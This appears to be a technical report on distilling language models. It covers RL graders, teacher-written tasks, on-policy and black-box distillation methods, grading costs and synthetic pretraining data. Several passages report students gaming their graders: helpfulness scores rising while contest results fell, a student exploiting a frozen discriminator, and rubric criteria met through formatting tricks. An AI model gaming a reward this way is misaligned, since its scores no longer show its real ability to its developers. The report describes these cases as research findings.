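After a cold start, a developer needs many tasks with reliable graders. To train R1's reasoning, DeepSeek assembled 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 programming-contest problems, 8,000 software bugs, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. It left out mathematical proofs because they were too hard to check.

An unreliable grader does more damage in RL than in SFT, because the student keeps moving towards whatever earns a high score. DeepSeek trained a separate model to score helpfulness, and saw the student's scores rise while its results in programming contests fell. DeepSeek therefore used such scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final round of RL.

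Graders also have to be fast. Testing a change to a large program takes so long that DeepSeek did little RL on software engineering. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real bugs, R1 solved 49.2% of the problems and V3 solved 42.0%. On AIME, where answers can be checked instantly, R1 scored 79.8% and V3 scored 39.2%.

Generating the attempts usually takes the most chip time, even though training on them needs roughly three times as much arithmetic per token. The model has to run through its parameters again for each token it writes, whereas a training step can use the chips much more efficiently by processing all the tokens of a finished attempt in parallel. Attempts also differ in length, and a batch isn't complete until the longest one is finished. R1-Zero's attempts could run to 32,768 tokens at first and 65,536 later. DeepSeek had the model draft several tokens at once to shorten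 the wait.

Many attempts are then wasted because their group contains only failures or only successes. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, keeps sampling until it has a full batch of groups with both failures and successes. In experiments by Yue and colleagues, it needed three to six times as many attempts per batch as other algorithms.

### Tasks written by a teacher

The mismatch between teacher and student affects only the attempts. As long as the student makes those itself, the question, the starting files and the tests can come from any source, so a developer can have a stronger model write them.

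According to Anthropic, Chinese developers have already used Claude to help build RL environments. Alibaba used it to help develop them, and Zhipu had it write tasks, solutions and tests. Xiaomi used it to reconstruct the software environments its customers had worked in from records of their sessions. These cases show that developers want this help, but Anthropic does not estimate how much it improved the resulting models.

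Having the teacher write RL tasks could be valuable because a model can sometimes write a task that it couldn't solve. For example, it could introduce a subtle bug into a working program and keep the original tests as the grader. A student that learned to fix such bugs through RL might become better at it than the teacher, which is hard to achieve by imitating the teacher's answers.

The tests still need checking, because a wrong one rewards wrong answers. DeepSeek needed tests for 7,655 programming-contest problems whose official tests were not public. It had a model write programs that generated test cases, then ran the tests on solutions that people had submitted to the contests. It discarded any test that a correct solution failed and selected tests that caught incorrect ones. This process still needed human-written solutions, but it didn't need a frontier teacher, because the model was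 DeepSeek's own V2.5, the predecessor of V3.

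## Teachers that judge the student's attempts in text

A teacher can also comment on the student's own attempts. RL with checkable answers gives an attempt of several thousand tokens a single score, and SFT trains the student on solutions that never start from its own half-finished work, so neither method shows where the student went wrong. The best-known method that does requires the teacher's probabilities, but since late 2025 researchers have published several that need only the teacher's text.

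### Mistakes that compound

A student trained on demonstrations learns only from situations the teacher encountered. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares this with learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose excellent moves come in positions a novice rarely reaches. A web agent that clicks the wrong date on a booking site may land on a page that wasn't in the demonstrations. It is more likely to make a second mistake there, which takes it even further from its training examples.

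Ishmam and Marino draw on a 2011 result by Ross and colleagues about how fast such errors can grow. Suppose the student makes a mistake with probability ε at each step in familiar situations, and gets every step wrong after its first mistake. A first mistake at step t of a T-step task makes T − t + 1 steps wrong, so the average number of wrong steps is at most about εT²/2. If the student instead recovers immediately after each mistake, the average is εT. With an error rate of 0.1%, a student that never recovers gets an average of 0.05 steps wrong in a 10-step task and 4.9 in a 100-step task, about 90 times as many. For a student that recovers, the average rises only tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.1.

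Ross and colleagues' remedy was to let the student act, ask an expert what it should have done in each situation it reached, and train it on those corrections. With this method, errors grow in proportion to the length of the task.

The quadratic figure is a worst case, and mistakes in written reasoning are usually easier to correct than it assumes. R1's traces include mistakes and their corrections, so students trained on them saw examples of recovery, though not from their own mistakes. An agent, however, may be unable to undo actions such as sending an email or deleting a file.

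### Scoring each token with the teacher's probabilities

On-policy distillation applies the same remedy to language models. The student writes an attempt, and the teacher computes the probability it would have given to each of the student's tokens. The usual loss at each position is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

L(reverse) = Σ_v p_S(v) log [p_S(v) / p_T(v)]

which is zero when the two models agree. L(full), the loss Hinton and colleagues used, weights each token by the teacher's probability. The reverse KL weights it by the student's, so it mainly penalizes what the student tends to write and the teacher would not.

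Summing over the whole vocabulary takes a lot of computation, so most developers score only the token the student sampled, according to *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (2026). The score is log p_T(y) − log p_S(y). In the earlier example, the teacher gave "vote", "meeting" and "decision" probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the student gave them 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. "Vote" therefore scores +1.10 if sampled, "meeting" −0.51 and "decision" −1.10. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes the method as a one-line change to GRPO that replaces the advantage with this score. A 5,000-token attempt then gets 5,000 scores instead of one.

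Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, drew attention to the method in October 2025. McKay, in *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models*, reports that a student reached 70% on AIME 2024 with 1,800 chip-hours of training, against 17,920 for RL. Those hours seem to come from Alibaba's Qwen3 report, whose recipe Thinking Machines reproduced, so they are probably not independent evidence for the one-tenth ratio mentioned earlier. Other estimates of the savings are larger, such as the thirtyfold cut in McKay's title and the 50- to 100-fold gain in *On Policy Distillation* (2026), a set of notes on later research. The ratio depends on where the student starts and which costs the comparison includes. None of these figures appears to include training the teacher.

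An outsider can't do this with a closed model, because if a commercial API gives probabilities at all, it gives them only for text its own model has just written. Miles, a training tool described by LMSYS (2026), runs a copy of the teacher alongside the student, which requires the teacher's weights.

Several Chinese developers have trained suitable teachers themselves. DeepSeek's in-house specialists each score the student's attempts in their own field. According to Hugging Face, developers train such specialists separately because skills gained in one stage of RL tend to fade in the next. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) calls training one student with several specialist teachers multi-teacher on-policy distillation, and reports that the student matched or beat the best specialist in most fields. Z.AI used an earlier version of GLM-5 as the teacher to restore skills the model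 had lost during later training. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists Moonshot's Kimi K3 among the models built with the multi-teacher method. All four companies appear in Anthropic's disclosures, but at this stage they can use their own models as teachers. Text from an outside teacher may still have helped train the specialists.

Having the student write the attempts may matter less here than these reports suggest. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a study in which well-tuned training on fixed teacher outputs did as well as the multi-teacher method, and simply merging the specialists' parameters recovered most of the gain. The teacher's probabilities can also mislead, because a teacher may give low probability to a correct solution it would not have written and high probability to a wrong one that resembles its own work (*Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation*, 2026).

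### Learning from a fixed set of teacher answers

The cheapest text-only methods collect the teacher's answers once, as SFT does, but use them differently. Generative adversarial distillation (GAD), which Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, adds a second model, the discriminator, that learns to tell the teacher's answers from the student's. It starts as a copy of the student and gives each answer a score, D. Its loss is

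−log σ(D(teacher's answer) − D(student's answer))

where σ converts the difference into a probability. The student trains with GRPO and uses D as its reward, so it earns more by writing answers that the discriminator takes for the teacher's. The discriminator keeps learning too. When the researchers froze it, the student learned to exploit it within about 300 steps and produced answers of up to 1,300 tokens that looked little like the teacher's.

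The GAD experiments used GPT-5-Chat's answers to 200,000 chat prompts to train five Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 students with 3 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o graded the students on a scale where 50 means as good as GPT-4o's own answers. On prompts like those in training, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 48.7 before distillation, 49.2 after SFT and 50.8 after GAD, while the teacher scored 51.7. Across all five students and four sets of prompts, GAD beat SFT by 1.5 points on average. Human judges also mostly preferred the answers of students trained with GAD.

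These are tests of chat, where a student can gain a lot by copying the teacher's style, as the imitators of 2023 did. The largest student even outscored its teacher. GAD did much worse on competition mathematics in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026). It raised a student's AIME 2024 score from 24.2% to only 27.5%, perhaps because the discriminator could tell the two models apart too easily to give useful scores.

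Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation*, found a related flaw. The discriminator learns to separate the teacher's answers from the student's, and for a given average score its loss is lowest when all the student's answers to a prompt score the same. But GRPO trains the student only on differences between those scores, which it divides by the scores' standard deviation. If seven of eight equally good answers score 0.70 and the eighth scores 0.72, the eighth gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it had been the only correct answer. In a full GAD run, about 15% of groups of answers had a standard deviation less than a quarter of the overall standard deviation. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tries to steady the scores by keeping some comparisons fixed while the student changes.

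SODA, published by Chen and colleagues in April 2026, uses no discriminator. They record the original student's answers once and pair each with the teacher's answer to the same prompt. After a short round of SFT, they apply direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the teacher's answer more likely relative to the student's old one. SODA beat SFT by a little over 2 points on average across four students, using the same teacher and tests as GAD. It matched or beat GAD in 15 of 16 comparisons, and training the 7-billion-parameter student took about 4 hours, compared with 40 for GAD.

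Collecting fresh answers from the student partway through training made the results worse, which is surprising if these methods work by keeping up with the student's current mistakes. Chen and colleagues explain that the fresh answers were no longer clearly worse than the teacher's. For the same reason, they limit the method to small students and expect trouble at around 72 billion parameters, about a ninth of the size of DeepSeek's V3.

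### Grading against a rubric

A developer that can pay for more requests can have the teacher grade every attempt. Hong and colleagues do this with rubrics, or lists of yes-or-no criteria. For each question, the teacher writes four answers and reads them alongside the student's eight current attempts. It lists 4 to 12 criteria that its answers tend to meet and the student's do not, and gives each a weight. It then grades each attempt separately, without seeing its own answers. An attempt's reward is the weighted share of criteria it meets, and the student trains on these rewards with GRPO.

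One problem was to find when n³ + 3n² + 2n + 1 is divisible by 2024, which never happens because the expression is always odd. One attempt made some progress, while another contained a made-up derivation to support a guess. A grader that gave only an overall score rated them 0.70 and 0.55. Under the rubric, the first received 0.77 and the second received 0.23 because it met only the criterion of stating a final answer.

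With GPT-5.2-chat as the teacher, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 student improved from 24.2% to 65.0% on AIME 2024, though its GPQA score rose by less than a point. The rubric contributed only a small part of the AIME gain, since training on an overall score from the same teacher gave 62.5%. The student's long reasoning was switched off in these runs. With it on, the student scored 70.4% before training and 75.4% after, so much of the larger gain probably came from restoring abilities Alibaba had already trained into the model.

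Hong and colleagues also used an open-weight teacher, Qwen3-30B-A3B, to compare text with logits. Averaged over four mathematics tests, the student scored 15.6% at the start, 17.3% after SFT, 32.8% after on-policy distillation with logits and 45.9% after training with rubrics. Rubrics carry less information than logits, but the researchers argue that they work better because the teacher's probabilities measure how closely an attempt resembles the teacher's own writing, not whether it is correct. Given one correct and one incorrect attempt, the rubric scored the correct one higher 90% of the time, while the teacher's probabilities did so only 35% of the time, which is worse than chance. The size of the gap may be specific to this setup, in which an improved logit method scored lower than its inventors had reported.

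A student can learn to exploit this grader too. Hong and colleagues saw incorrect attempts meet the criteria through formatting tricks or keywords, but in fewer than 2% of cases and mostly early in training. They attribute the low rate to the heavily weighted criteria that check the final answer.

### Turning written feedback into token scores

A rubric still gives one score for a whole attempt. Ishmam and Marino instead have the teacher find the first wrong step in a failed web task and rewrite the episode from there in the student's style. On their TimeWarp benchmark, this method beat copying demonstrations, RL and other kinds of teacher editing by about 5.5 to 10.7 points. In *Step-Level On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the teacher writes only the next step from each point the student reached, and the requests can run in parallel.

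Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EvoOPD*, turn the teacher's comments into scores for individual tokens. The student makes eight attempts at a question with a known answer. For the wrong ones, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash locates the faulty passage and writes a hint that does not give away the answer. The software then puts the hint into the student's context and recomputes the probability of each token in that passage. Tokens that become less likely are probably part of the mistake, so training pushes against them harder:

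adjusted advantage = A × (1 + d/6)

A is the attempt's ordinary advantage, which is negative for a wrong attempt. d is the drop in the token's log probability, capped at 3. If the hint lowers a token's probability from 0.4 to 0.1, d is 1.39 and the push against that token grows by 23%. All the probabilities come from the student, so the teacher supplies only text. The researchers also revise the instructions for writing hints during training, and keep a revision only if its hints help the student correct more of its errors.

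The table gives average scores on six mathematics contests and five coding benchmarks for Qwen3 students of three sizes, all with long reasoning switched off.

| Training | Math, 1.7 billion | Math, 4 billion | Math, 8 billion | Code, 1.7 billion | Code, 4 billion | Code, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8 | 16.5 | 16.4 | 34.0 | 44.0 | 48.3 |
| SFT | 8.0 | 16.5 | 16.6 | 34.0 | 43.9 | 48.3 |
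| RL with answer checks | 15.8 | 35.7 | 32.8 | 36.3 | 46.0 | 51.9 |
| Rubrics | 22.6 | 38.1 | 45.2 | 34.6 | 45.6 | 49.1 |
| EvoOPD | 25.0 | 40.4 | 46.9 | 37.4 | 47.5 | 53.3 |

SFT added almost nothing, probably because these students had already been through Alibaba's post-training and had no room to use long traces. RL with answer checks is a more useful comparison because it needs no teacher. In mathematics, it produced four-fifths of EvoOPD's gain for the 4-billion-parameter student and just over half for the largest. In coding, rubrics did worse than RL at every size. Tests already score code reliably, so the teacher's judgments may have added mostly noise. The hints did help, since without them the same recipe brought the smallest student to only 16.5 in mathematics instead of 25.0.

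### The grading bill

GAD and SODA can reuse one set of teacher answers throughout training, but rubrics and EvoOPD need the teacher at every step because the student's attempts are always new. The table shows the bill for one million attempts of 10,000 tokens each, at illustrative frontier-model prices of $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, including hidden reasoning. It assumes the teacher's four reference answers are equally long and leaves out the cost of generating them.

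| Task | Tokens read per attempt | Tokens written per attempt | Cost per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking the attempt | 11,000 | 2,000 | $105,000 |
| Writing a rubric for each group of eight | 15,000 | 250 | $81,000 |
| Total | 26,000 | 2,250 | $186,000 |

R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts during training. Marking them all at these prices, even without new rubrics, would cost about $560,000, nearly three times what DeepSeek reported for the whole run. Attempts by agents can be much longer, and an attempt of 200,000 tokens would cost a dollar just to read.

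Small experiments are much cheaper. Hong and colleagues estimate that a full run costs about $1,500 for up to 136,000 attempts, or roughly $11,000 per million attempts at that maximum. They capped each attempt at 8,192 tokens, and their estimate depends on which teacher's prices they used. Zhu and colleagues used 187 million teacher tokens in one mathematics run, which would cost about $2,800 at the prices assumed above.

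A developer may not need a frontier model as the grader. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, the student averaged 49.3% on the four mathematics tests with GPT-5.2-chat as teacher and grader, and 45.9% with Qwen3-30B-A3B, which anyone can download. The drop in score is modest and the developer avoids the API altogether, but a model of that size would be a poor judge of work by a student near the frontier.

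Lambert's view that Claude Fable is too expensive to grade attempts during RL is therefore plausible for long attempts and large runs. Anthropic's reports of Chinese developers using Claude as a grader are consistent with this view. The February disclosure attributed 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek. Even if every exchange had graded an attempt, they would have covered only 293 of R1-Zero's 10,400 training steps. In September, Anthropic said Zhipu had used Claude to judge model outputs and to score and filter training data, and Xiaomi had used it to judge some answers. Filtering takes one judgment per example, and the developer can reuse the filtered set. Judging 800,000 examples as long as R1's would cost about $65,000 at the prices above.

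DeepSeek and Zhipu could also have trained their own cheaper graders on Claude's judgments and used them to mark millions of attempts. A fairly small number of exchanges could then have influenced a large RL run, and counts of API traffic would not reveal that influence.

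## Why teacher outputs help less in pretraining

DeepSeek fine-tuned R1's smaller students on about 4.3 billion tokens. It pretrained V3, the model it built R1 from, on 14.8 trillion tokens, over 3,000 times as many. Generating that much text with a frontier model is very expensive, and a student learns little from most of it that it couldn't learn from free web text. Synthetic text is still useful in pretraining, but a small open model can generate much of it.

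### The price of a corpus

Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million tokens written, according to *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026), from the price tracker ModelIndex, lists the same prices for OpenAI's best model. Frontier models cost less in 2025, when OpenAI charged $10 per million written tokens for GPT-5 and Anthropic charged $25 for Claude Opus 4.5. The table shows what the text for different stages of training would cost at each price.

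| Stage and model | Tokens | At $10 | At $25 | At $40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, Olmo 3 | 20 billion | $200,000 | $500,000 | $800,000 |
| Midtraining, Olmo 3 | 100 billion | $1 million | $2.5 million | $4 million |
| Pretraining, DeepSeek-V3 | 14.8 trillion | $148 million | $370 million | $592 million |
| Pretraining, Kimi K2 | 15.5 trillion | $155 million | $388 million | $620 million |
| Pretraining, Qwen3 | 36 trillion | $360 million | $900 million | $1.44 billion |

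Buying a corpus the size of V3's from a frontier model would have cost between 26 and 106 times the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for the final training run, and DeepSeek would still have had to pay for the training. Hidden reasoning raises the cost further because the customer pays for it but doesn't receive it. If the teacher writes three hidden tokens for every visible one, each usable token costs four times the listed price.

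The NSA, CISA and FBI object that DeepSeek's figure leaves out the cost of distilled data. They may be right, but that data can't have been a large part of the pretraining corpus unless DeepSeek spent far more on it than on the training run or paid far less than the listed prices.

### How much text the campaigns collected

The campaigns that Anthropic reported look large enough to matter even for pretraining. Lambert estimates 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax in Interconnects, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* attributes 151 million exchanges to Alibaba. On the same assumption, those would contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, or 10% to 26% of V3's corpus.

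Most of those tokens were probably not new text from Claude. Alibaba's campaign concentrated on software engineering and other long agent tasks. An agent makes many requests, and each one normally includes the whole history of the task, so the model rereads the same instructions, files and earlier steps each time.

Suppose an agent starts with 5,000 tokens of instructions and code and finishes its task in 30 requests. Each time, Claude writes 400 tokens and the software returns 600 tokens of results, such as the output of a test, so the requests grow from 5,000 tokens to 34,000. Over the whole task, Claude reads 585,000 tokens and writes 12,000. That is an average of 19,900 tokens per exchange, well inside Lambert's range.

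| Kind of text | Tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| New text from Claude | 12,000 | 2% |
| New instructions, files and results | 22,400 | 4% |
| Repeats of earlier text | 562,600 | 94% |

Providers charge much less for repeated input. According to *Claude Fable 5.2 API Pricing & Speed* (2026), input stored from an earlier request costs $0.20 per million tokens, a fortieth of the normal input price. Without the small extra charge for storing text, the 30 requests would cost about 86 cents in total, or 3 cents each. If all 19,900 tokens were newly written, each exchange would cost 80 cents.

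At 400 new tokens per exchange, Alibaba would have collected 60 billion tokens of Claude's writing. Because Alibaba wanted reasoning traces, which are long, 2,000 tokens per exchange may be more realistic. That would give about 300 billion tokens, or 2% of V3's corpus. Single questions with long answers would contain a much higher share of new text, and Anthropic has not published the token counts needed to check these estimates. The US agencies describe "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges", which suggests far less than trillions but is too vague to calculate from.

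Some exchanges add to the total but only improve a trace the developer already had, as when Zhipu used Claude to clean up reasoning it had collected earlier.

A few hundred billion tokens is far more than any published fine-tuning set contains and enough for a whole midtraining stage, but it is a small share of pretraining data.

### What a teacher's token adds

The teacher's text might still be worth its price if the student learned much more from each token than from a token of web text. A developer with an in-house teacher can get that benefit from the teacher's logits, but an outsider gets only one sampled token at each position. Web text also provides one token at each position, so any advantage has to come from the content of the teacher's text.

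For predicting how people write, the teacher's text is slightly worse. The teacher learned its probabilities from human text and got some of them wrong. A student that copied the teacher perfectly would have this average loss on human writing:

−Σ_v p_H(v) log p_T(v)

Here p_H(v) is the probability that a human writer continues with token v. Suppose that after "The committee postponed the", people write "vote", "meeting" and "decision" with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, while the teacher's probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, as before. A perfect copy of the teacher has a loss of 1.08, while a model with the human probabilities would have a loss of 1.03. More text from the teacher cannot close this gap, because it only brings the copy closer to the teacher's probabilities.

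That matters less than it may seem, because customers don't buy chatbots to predict web pages. A teacher's worked solution may be much more useful than the average page. But pretraining also has to supply broad knowledge, which is harder for an outsider to get from a teacher's outputs.

A model can state many facts that it rarely mentions unprompted. If a fact appears in one of every ten million documents and the teacher mentions it equally often, a developer that samples ten million documents of 1,000 tokens each would pay $400,000 at current prices and still have a 37% chance of never seeing it. One appearance would rarely be enough for the student to learn it. Commercial sampling settings make this worse. Claude never samples the least likely tokens, so an unlikely name may never appear in a given context, however often the developer repeats the request.

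Asking the teacher directly works better, but the developer has to know what to ask. To ask about an obscure bridge or an eighteenth-century botanist, it needs a list of bridges and botanists, which usually comes from documents about them that it can train on directly.

Models also repeat themselves more than people do. In 2025, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 language models for a metaphor about time, fifty times each. Most of the answers were versions of "time is a river", and a smaller group compared time to a weaver. Post-training encourages this repetition by rewarding a narrow range of good answers. Repetition is harmless when a student model needs to learn one sound way of solving an equation, but a pretraining corpus should contain a wide variety of text, including court records, recipes, bad jokes and arguments between strangers.

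The teacher's base model would be a better source of such text, because it has not yet been trained to write like an assistant. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not sell access to the base models behind their current flagships. A customer can ask Claude to imitate an angry forum post, but its assistant training still shapes the result.

### Pretraining with logits

Companies that own their teacher can avoid most of these problems by having the teacher score existing text instead of writing new text. The student trains on ordinary web pages and, at each position, learns from the teacher's probabilities for the next token. The training text keeps the variety of human writing, and the student learns more from each token than it would from the text alone. Outsiders can't do this with a closed model because its API doesn't return probabilities for text they supply.

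*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) measured how much such a teacher helps. The researchers, mostly at Apple, pretrained models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text and used some of them to teach others. The students trained on pages the teacher had not seen in training, and learned only from the teacher's probabilities for the next word, not from the word that actually followed.

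The researchers first fitted a formula for ordinary pretraining:

L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable, and the other letters are constants fitted to the experiments. Larger models and more data both reduce the loss, but by less and less. For a student with a teacher, the formula becomes

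L_S = L_T + m × (A′/N^α′ + B′/D^β′)^γ′

The student's loss is the teacher's loss, L_T, plus a term for how imperfectly the student imitates the teacher. The factor m measures how hard this teacher is for this student to imitate, and it depends on L_T and on the loss the student would have reached by ordinary pretraining. The teacher's size affects the student's loss only by changing L_T. The fitted formulas predicted the measured losses to within about 1%.

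As the teacher improves, its loss L_T falls but the student's imitation error m rises. The student gains at first, but eventually m rises faster than L_T falls, and a better teacher produces a worse student. Researchers call this the capacity gap. For example, if a new teacher's loss is 0.10 lower but the student's imitation error is 0.12 higher, the student's loss rises by 0.02. Busbridge and colleagues found that the gap depends on how well each model can learn, and that size is only one part of this. Their result may be related to the trouble small students have learning from strong teachers in fine-tuning, though the fine-tuning experiments used text and measured test scores.

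They then asked when a developer should use a teacher at all:

- With a limited number of training tokens and a good teacher already available, distillation gives the lower loss.
- With enough tokens or computing power, ordinary pretraining catches up with distillation and can overtake it, even if the teacher costs nothing.
- The amount of computing at which it catches up rises with the size of the student, so larger students benefit from a teacher for longer.
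- A developer that wants one student and would have to train the teacher first should pretrain the student directly.

Ordinary pretraining wins in the long run because it learns from the text itself, while the student learns from another model's approximation.

Even a free teacher takes computing power to run. Training a student takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and scoring a token with the teacher takes about two per parameter of the teacher. If the teacher has three times as many parameters as the student, scoring the corpus takes about as much computation as training on it. A developer could score its corpus with an open-weight teacher, provided it can handle the difference between the two models' vocabularies. But a company short of chips would have to give up a good part of the computing power it has for training.

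These results come from the most favorable case for a follower, since the students had the teacher's complete probabilities. They measure the loss on web text, so they are weak evidence about mathematics or coding. The largest model was also small by current standards, so the results may not hold for a model like V3. Still, they make it unlikely that a developer with trillions of web tokens and enough chips loses much by pretraining without a teacher.

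### Google, Meta and other owners

Google has used the method in several generations of its open-weight Gemma models. For Gemma 2, it trained a model of about 2 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, once in the ordinary way and once with a larger teacher. The ordinary model averaged 60.3 points on three benchmarks, and the distilled one averaged 67.7. This result fits the expectation that distillation works better when the token budget is fairly small and the teacher already exists. For Gemma 3, Google saved computing and storage by sampling 256 of the teacher's token probabilities at each position, whereas OpenAI's API returns at most 20.

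Meta went further with Llama 4 in 2025. It trained the Maverick model alongside a much larger one, Behemoth, that was still being trained, which is called codistillation. Behemoth's own training already required computing probabilities for most of the text, so Meta could use them for Maverick with little extra computation. Epoch AI points out that in codistillation the smaller model sees as much data as the larger one, and doubts that an outsider could do much of this through an API. Even a very large teacher doesn't guarantee a good student, since Llama 4 disappointed many developers.

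Busbridge and colleagues list NVIDIA's Minitron models and Apple's own models as further successes, but they also cite one team that got worse models from distillation than from ordinary pretraining. The newer cases are mostly in post-training, where DeepSeek, Xiaomi and NVIDIA merge specialist teachers into one model. According to Hugging Face, the new Gemma 4 report also describes a post-training recipe similar to Gemma 3's, which relied on distillation. Companies do not always publish how they pretrain, so the absence of newer pretraining examples may be due to secrecy.

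### Rewriting web pages

Synthetic text does help in pretraining, and the method with the best evidence is rewriting existing pages. A developer takes a document from the web and has a model rewrite it as, for example, an encyclopedia article or a set of questions and answers. The original pages supply the facts and the variety of subjects. The model removes clutter, makes the explanations clearer and rewords the content, which helps because a student model retains facts better when its training data presents them in several forms.

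Moonshot tested this for Kimi K2. It trained one copy of a model on the same Wikipedia text ten times and another on ten different rewrites of that text, once each. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the first copy answered 23.8% correctly and the second 28.9%. Because of this result, Moonshot rewrote parts of K2's pretraining corpus. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that Moonshot trained K2 on data from GPT-4o, but they list fine-tuning, RL, software engineering and mathematics as the uses of Moonshot's distillation and don't mention rewriting web pages.

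NVIDIA has done the same on a larger scale. Its Nemotron-CC corpus, published in late 2024, contains 6.3 trillion tokens, of which 1.9 trillion are synthetic. An 8-billion-parameter model that took about half its training text from this corpus scored 5 points higher than Meta's Llama 3.1 of the same size on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, but only half a point higher on average across ten tasks.

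The most systematic comparison is *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), by Kang and colleagues. They trained about 600 models of up to 3 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens each. They trained some models only on web pages, some only on synthetic text, and some on a mixture that was one third or two thirds synthetic. They tested three kinds of synthetic text: pages rewritten in a polished style, pages rewritten as questions and answers, and textbook chapters that a model composed using a web page only as a starting point.

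Training on rewritten pages alone was no faster than training on ordinary ones. Mixing one part rewritten text with two parts web text worked much better, and with large amounts of data it reached the same loss five to ten times faster. The best share of rewritten text settled at around 30%. Training on textbooks alone gave noticeably worse results than training on web text in many subjects, especially with little data.

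This is a large effect, and it shows that synthetic data can be useful in pretraining. But the mixtures worked because two thirds of the text was still human, and the experiments measured loss in small models. It is unknown whether a model with hundreds of billions of parameters would train five times faster.

### Does the rewriter have to be a frontier model?

The evidence so far suggests that good rewrites don't require Claude or GPT, so developers without access to them are not at a serious disadvantage here. Kang and colleagues used Mistral 7B, an open-weight model from 2023, for all their synthetic text in these experiments, and found that larger generators did not reliably produce better training data than models of about 8 billion parameters. NVIDIA wrote the synthetic part of Nemotron-CC with a 12-billion-parameter open model. In BeyondWeb, a 2025 study by the data company DatologyAI,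 increasing the rewriter's size from 1 billion to 3 billion parameters raised the student's average score by 1.5 points, and going from 3 billion to 8 billion added only 0.4.

A small model can do the rewriting because the source document already contains the information. The model has to understand a page and restate it without mistakes, which is much easier than knowing the subject. A small model is also far cheaper. Having Fable 5.2 write Nemotron-CC's 1.9 trillion synthetic tokens would cost $76 million, not counting the input. A 12-billion-parameter model running on a developer's own chips would need about 4.6 × 10²² operations to write them, about 1.4% of the operations used to train V3. Generating text uses chips less efficiently than training, so the share of chip time would be higher but still manageable.

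Microsoft's Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from December 2024, is the best evidence that a frontier teacher can contribute a lot to pretraining by writing text from its own knowledge. Microsoft produced about 400 billion tokens of synthetic text, using OpenAI's GPT-4 models as the main teacher, and repeated it until it made up 40% of Phi-4's pretraining tokens. At GPT-4o's list price of $10 per million output tokens, 400 billion tokens would cost $4 million. That is far less than the hundreds of millions of dollars in the table because Microsoft didn't replace the whole corpus or buy new text for every pass.

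After post-training, Phi-4 beat GPT-4o on GPQA (56.1% to 50.6%) and on competition mathematics, but it scored 3.0% on SimpleQA, against GPT-4o's 39.4%. Phi-4 is small, and small models store fewer facts, so the synthetic text explains only part of the SimpleQA gap. Still, this is the pattern one would expect if a teacher's writing passes on reasoning much better than knowledge.

A well-funded follower could copy this recipe with text from today's frontier models. It would have to design its prompts carefully to keep the synthetic text varied, as Microsoft did by using web pages, books and code as starting points. The follower would get a base model that reasons well for its size, but would still need human text for most of the model's knowledge. It is less clear that the recipe would add much to a very large base model, because the trillions of web tokens it trains on already contain a great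 deal of reasoning.

### Midtraining

Midtraining lies between these two cases. It needs only tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, which an API customer could afford. Olmo 3's midtraining mix has 100 billion tokens, and buying that many from Fable 5.2 would cost $4 million, excluding hidden reasoning. That is less than the cost of V3's final training run. The mix Ai2 actually used combined web text, code, mathematics and synthetic material, including reasoning traces from other companies' models.

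The stage is also valuable because it comes towards the end of pretraining, when developers reduce the size of each training update and the text a model sees has a strong effect on how it behaves afterwards. A few billion tokens of worked solutions would have little effect if scattered through 15 trillion tokens of web pages, but at the end they can prepare the model for the fine-tuning and RL that follow.

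Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University showed how much this can matter in a 2025 project called OctoThinker. Small Llama models had improved much less from RL on mathematics than Qwen models of the same size. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 200 billion more tokens, mostly mathematical web text, and then on 20 billion tokens that included many step-by-step solutions. After RL, the best version performed about as well as a comparable Qwen model. A developer could therefore repair the base model's weakness without restarting pretraining.

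Lambert considers it unhelpful to separate midtraining from SFT when teaching a model to reason. A developer can use the same traces in either stage, and the choice depends mostly on how many traces it has. If a company releases a model after midtraining and describes it as a strong base model, some of that strength may therefore come from a teacher.

Epoch AI notes that Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with one-sixth as many training tokens. Its training recipe combined distillation with many other improvements in data, so Epoch treats the sixfold reduction as an upper bound on the savings from the methods in the paper.

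### AI text already on the web

A developer that never sends a request to a frontier model still trains on text that frontier models wrote. Graphite, a search marketing firm, ran an AI detector on 65,000 English-language articles from Common Crawl, the public web archive that many developers use for pretraining. The share of new articles classified as AI-written reached about half by late 2024, then stopped rising. Detectors make mistakes. New articles are also a small part of an archive that goes back many years, so the AI-written share of a whole corpus must be much lower.

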